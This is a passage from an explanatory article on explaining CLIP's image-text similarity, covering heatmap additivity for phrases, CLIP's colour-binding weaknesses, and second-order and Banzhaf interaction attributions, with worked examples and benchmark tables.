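The idea is older than CLIP's heatmaps. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) describes Contrastive LRP, which subtracts one relevance map from another to cancel the parts they share. Schneider cites the computer scientist Tim Miller's view that explanations are inherently contrastive and answer the question "Why this rather than that?" The answer depends on the alternative, so the dog's body would be strong evidence again if "dog" were compared with "car" instead of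 "wolf". CLIP Surgery and TextSpan subtract an average over many prompts, so their maps compare a prompt with the whole list, not with its closest alternative.

Taking the gradient of the probability also explains the difference. For two prompts,

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{dog}}}{\partial A} = 100\,p_{\text{dog}}\,(1-p_{\text{dog}})\,\frac{\partial (s_{\text{dog}}-s_{\text{wolf}})}{\partial A}.$$

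The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.105 at a probability of 88 per cent and 0.001 at 99.9 per cent, so the gradient almost disappears when the probability is close to 100 per cent. The gradient of the score difference doesn't shrink in this way. The choice of target therefore changes what a map means, but according to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, a few papers on image-text models don't specify whether they differentiated a similarity, a loss or some other output.

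### Phrases and the sum of their words

A phrase such as "white horse" describes something that is both white and a horse. Zhao and colleagues tested whether Grad-ECLIP's maps reflect this, using 30 COCO images for adjective-noun pairs and 30 for verb-noun pairs. For each image they chose a base word ("horse"), a word that fitted the image ("young") and one that didn't ("white"). They combined the separate maps of the two words in a phrase in three ways and measured the cosine similarity of each result to the map of the whole phrase.

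| Combination of the word maps | Matching adjective + noun | Matching verb + noun | Mismatched adjective + noun | Mismatched verb + noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Maximum | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

The product fits worst, even though it keeps heat only where both words match, as one would expect for "white horse". The map for "white horse" still highlights a horse that isn't white. In the same image, the map for "young horse" is hotter on the young horse but still highlights the others. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP takes a phrase apart, matches each word and adds up the results. They suggest that this ability to combine familiar concepts could be the source of CLIP's strong zero-shot performance.

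The cosines don't clearly show whether a phrase's map is the sum of its words' maps or just the map for one word. Suppose the noun's map is (10, 2, 0) and the adjective's is (2, 3, 0). Their sum, (12, 5, 0), has a cosine of 0.98 with the noun's map. For "white horse", the map for "white" is blank, so the sum is the map for "horse". The high similarity for mismatched phrases may therefore mean only that the wrong word barely changed the map.

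Some additivity also follows from the formula. For a fixed image, Grad-ECLIP's gradient $g$ is a linear function of the text vector, and its spatial weight $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the text. If the text encoder represents "white horse" as roughly the sum of its vectors for "white" and "horse", the maps must roughly add up too, apart from the effect of the ReLU. The method's single-head simplification isn't the cause, since the same would be true with all 12 heads. CLIP's score is also linear in the text vector, because the image encoder never receives the prompt and the comparison is a dot product. The score can therefore reflect the meaning of the combination only if the text encoder's vector for the phrase differs from the sum of its word vectors.

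### CLIP's limits and the map's limits

If the heatmap for "white horse" highlights the brown horse, CLIP may not connect the colour to the animal. Alternatively, CLIP may detect the mismatch but the heatmap fails to show it. Tests that use only CLIP's scores can distinguish between the two explanations.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether CLIP could match an image to the correct caption, such as "orange square and blue triangle", over the same caption with the colours swapped. CLIP chose correctly in 56, 51 and 50 per cent of cases on three datasets, where guessing gives 50. The paper also trained linear classifiers to predict each object's colour from the image vector or the text vector alone. It concludes that each encoder stores which colour belongs to which object, and that CLIP fails when comparing the two vectors.

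Descriptions influence the score much less than class names do. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP with labels alone ("a photo of a bird"), with descriptions alone ("a red beak and striped wings") and with both. Average accuracy was 78.24 per cent with labels alone and 24.31 per cent with descriptions alone. When a prediction counted only if CLIP chose both the right label and a matching description, accuracy was 2.28 per cent.

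They also measured how far the similarity, multiplied by 100, fell when one part of the prompt was wrong. A wrong label such as "car" for a bird lowered it by an average of 5.91. A wrong description such as "a bird with blue wheels" lowered it by only 0.23, and on a dataset of flowers the wrong descriptions scored slightly higher than the right ones. In a choice between the right prompt and the wrong one, these gaps give the right one a probability of 99.7 and 56 per cent respectively. The second gap may be small partly because a language model wrote the descriptions for each class and a given photograph may not show the feature described, though blue wheels on a bird should still be easy to reject.

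Given these results, CLIP's own weakness probably explains much of the additivity, but the heatmap adds another problem. In the scores that Zhao and colleagues recorded, a mismatched phrase usually scored below the noun alone, so CLIP reacted slightly to the wrong adjective. The map still looked like the map for "horse". The ReLU removes evidence against the phrase, and rescaling hides a general drop in heat. The horse is also the part of the image that best supports "white horse", so heat on the horse would be correct even for a model that understood the phrase. A difference map for "white horse" against "brown horse" would be a better test, because the shared word largely cancels out.

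The same caution applies to the map for "a green square" that covered a red square and a green circle. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report a similar failure with a picture of a dog behind a flower pot. The map for "a dog" focused on the dog, but the map for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered over the dog, the pot and the background. They attribute such failures to single neurons that respond to several features, such as one in layer 16 that is active for both circles and squares. They found that pairs of features that shared more neurons were harder to tell apart in the image vectors, but they describe the correlation as weak.

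Grad-ECLIP's maps also match some kinds of attribute better than others. On 50 images of simple 3D shapes, Zhao and colleagues compared the map for each attribute with a mask of the objects that had it. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location. Adding "left" to "sphere" didn't change the similarity. They conclude that CLIP hardly uses words for relative position, although a fault in Grad-ECLIP could also explain these maps.

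### Matching words to regions

For a caption with several words, a heatmap shows which regions mattered, and a word map shows which words mattered. Neither shows which word matched which region. Suppose a caption mentions a dog and a frisbee, and each combination of word and region adds to the score as follows:

| | Dog region, correct match | Frisbee region, correct match | Dog region, swapped match | Frisbee region, swapped match |
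|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "frisbee" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

In both cases, each region totals 0.10 and so does each word, so the heatmap and the word map are the same whether CLIP matched the words correctly or swapped them. Researchers call such maps first-order because they give one value to each patch or word. A separate map for "dog" would explain the score of a different text, one without the word's original context. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* therefore recommends that papers using heatmaps as evidence of word-region matching state which text is being explained and how they combined the words.

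Second-order methods assign a value to each pair. If the image vector were a sum of patch contributions $u_i$ and the text vector a sum of word contributions $c_t$, the score would split exactly:

$$s = \Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_t c_t\Big) = \sum_{i,t} u_i\cdot c_t.$$

The heatmap adds up these terms over the words, which is where the pairing gets lost.

The real encoders aren't linear, so Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, estimate the contributions. They compare the image with a black image and the caption with a row of padding tokens. With $x_i$ for the features of patch $i$, $y_t$ for those of word $t$, and $x_i^0$ and $y_t^0$ for the same features in the two references, they compute

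$$u_i = \bar J_i\,(x_i-x_i^0), \qquad c_t = \bar K_t\,(y_t-y_t^0), \qquad C_{it} = u_i\cdot c_t.$$

Here $\bar J_i$ contains the derivatives of every entry of the image vector with respect to $x_i$, averaged over 50 steps from the black image's features to the real ones. $\bar K_t$ does the same for the text. Apart from numerical error, the values $C_{it}$ add up to

$$s(\text{image, caption}) - s(\text{black, caption}) - s(\text{image, padding}) + s(\text{black, padding}).$$

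Moeller and colleagues assume that the last three scores are close to zero, so that the pairs add up to CLIP's score. CLIP gives substantial scores even to mismatched captions, so this assumption may not hold. For example, if the four scores were 0.30, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.19, the pairs would add up to only 0.11 of CLIP's 0.30.

The method also needs far more computation than a single gradient. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output dimension, so each of the 50 steps needs one pass for every dimension of the shared space. To reduce the computation, Moeller and colleagues stop at the second-to-last hidden layer, where the patches have already exchanged information.

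They tested the second-order method on COCO objects that a caption mentioned and that appeared once in the image. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the hottest patch for the object's word fell inside the object's bounding box in 79.0 per cent of cases. Interaction-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM for pairs, reached 54.6 per cent, and multiplying the hidden features directly reached 38.1 per cent. With an OpenCLIP model of the same size, the second-order method reached 63.3 per cent, which rose to 83.2 per cent after the model was fine-tuned on COCO captions.

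In images with two different objects, Moeller and colleagues also found that the value between a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases, while the value between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6 per cent. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's score, which a heatmap without negative values can't show. About half of the clear failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields and bathrooms.

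Researchers can lose this information again when they process the values. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses second-order values to predict which pictured objects people look at while they listen to a sentence. It removes the negative values and scales the rest to sum to one, which worked best for predicting gaze. But after this scaling, a word that matches nothing well gets as much total heat as one that matches strongly.

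### Interaction values from masked images and captions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use masking instead of gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words and records CLIP's score for what remains visible. It then fits a formula with one term for each token and one for each pair:

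$$\hat s(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij},$$

where $M$ is the set of visible tokens. Suppose there is just one region and one word. If the score is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.12 with only the region visible, 0.14 with only the word visible and 0.30 with both visible, then their interaction is 0.30 − 0.12 − 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.14.

With many tokens, the formula can't match every score, so FIxLIP minimises the squared error over random masks that leave each token visible with probability $p$. At a value such as 0.7, the masked images and captions tend to stay recognisable. The fitted values also give an ordinary heatmap, in which token $i$ has the value $e_i + p\sum_{j} e_{ij}$.

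In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heatmap could have highlighted the patch, but it wouldn't have shown that CLIP had matched it with "doll".

An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens together have 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues use about two million scores per explanation. To reduce the work, they mask images and captions separately and compare every masked image with every masked caption, so they need only about 1,450 of each. This made the whole calculation about five times faster. For large inputs, they can also consider only the 72 most important tokens, which leaves 2,556 pairs.

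Later papers build on FIxLIP. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports better estimates using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical version of CLIP and uses a parser to group words.

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether a method can tell several objects apart by combining four ImageNet pictures into one image and naming one to four of the objects in the prompt. The score is the share of the total interaction with the right sign, which is positive between a word and the picture it names and negative elsewhere. A random explanation scores 0.25.

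| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheferCAM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values (masking, one value per token) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

CheferCAM and Grad-ECLIP may have found the objects despite the fall to 0.28, because a first-order method makes only one map for all the words. With four objects, only about a quarter of the heat in that map can belong to any one word. The comparison didn't include separate Grad-ECLIP maps for each word, which would probably have scored much higher.

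Moeller and colleagues' method is ahead with two or more objects, but it did worse than FIxLIP when Baniecki and colleagues inserted and deleted tokens. They say this is because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within the image or within the caption.

Neither method fully explains a phrase such as "white horse". Separate values for "white" and "horse" with the same image region don't show whether CLIP required one object to have both properties. Showing this would take a joint value for the two words and the region. Baniecki and colleagues leave such higher-order interactions to future work. For 226 tokens, there are about 1.9 million groups of three, 75 times the number of pairs.
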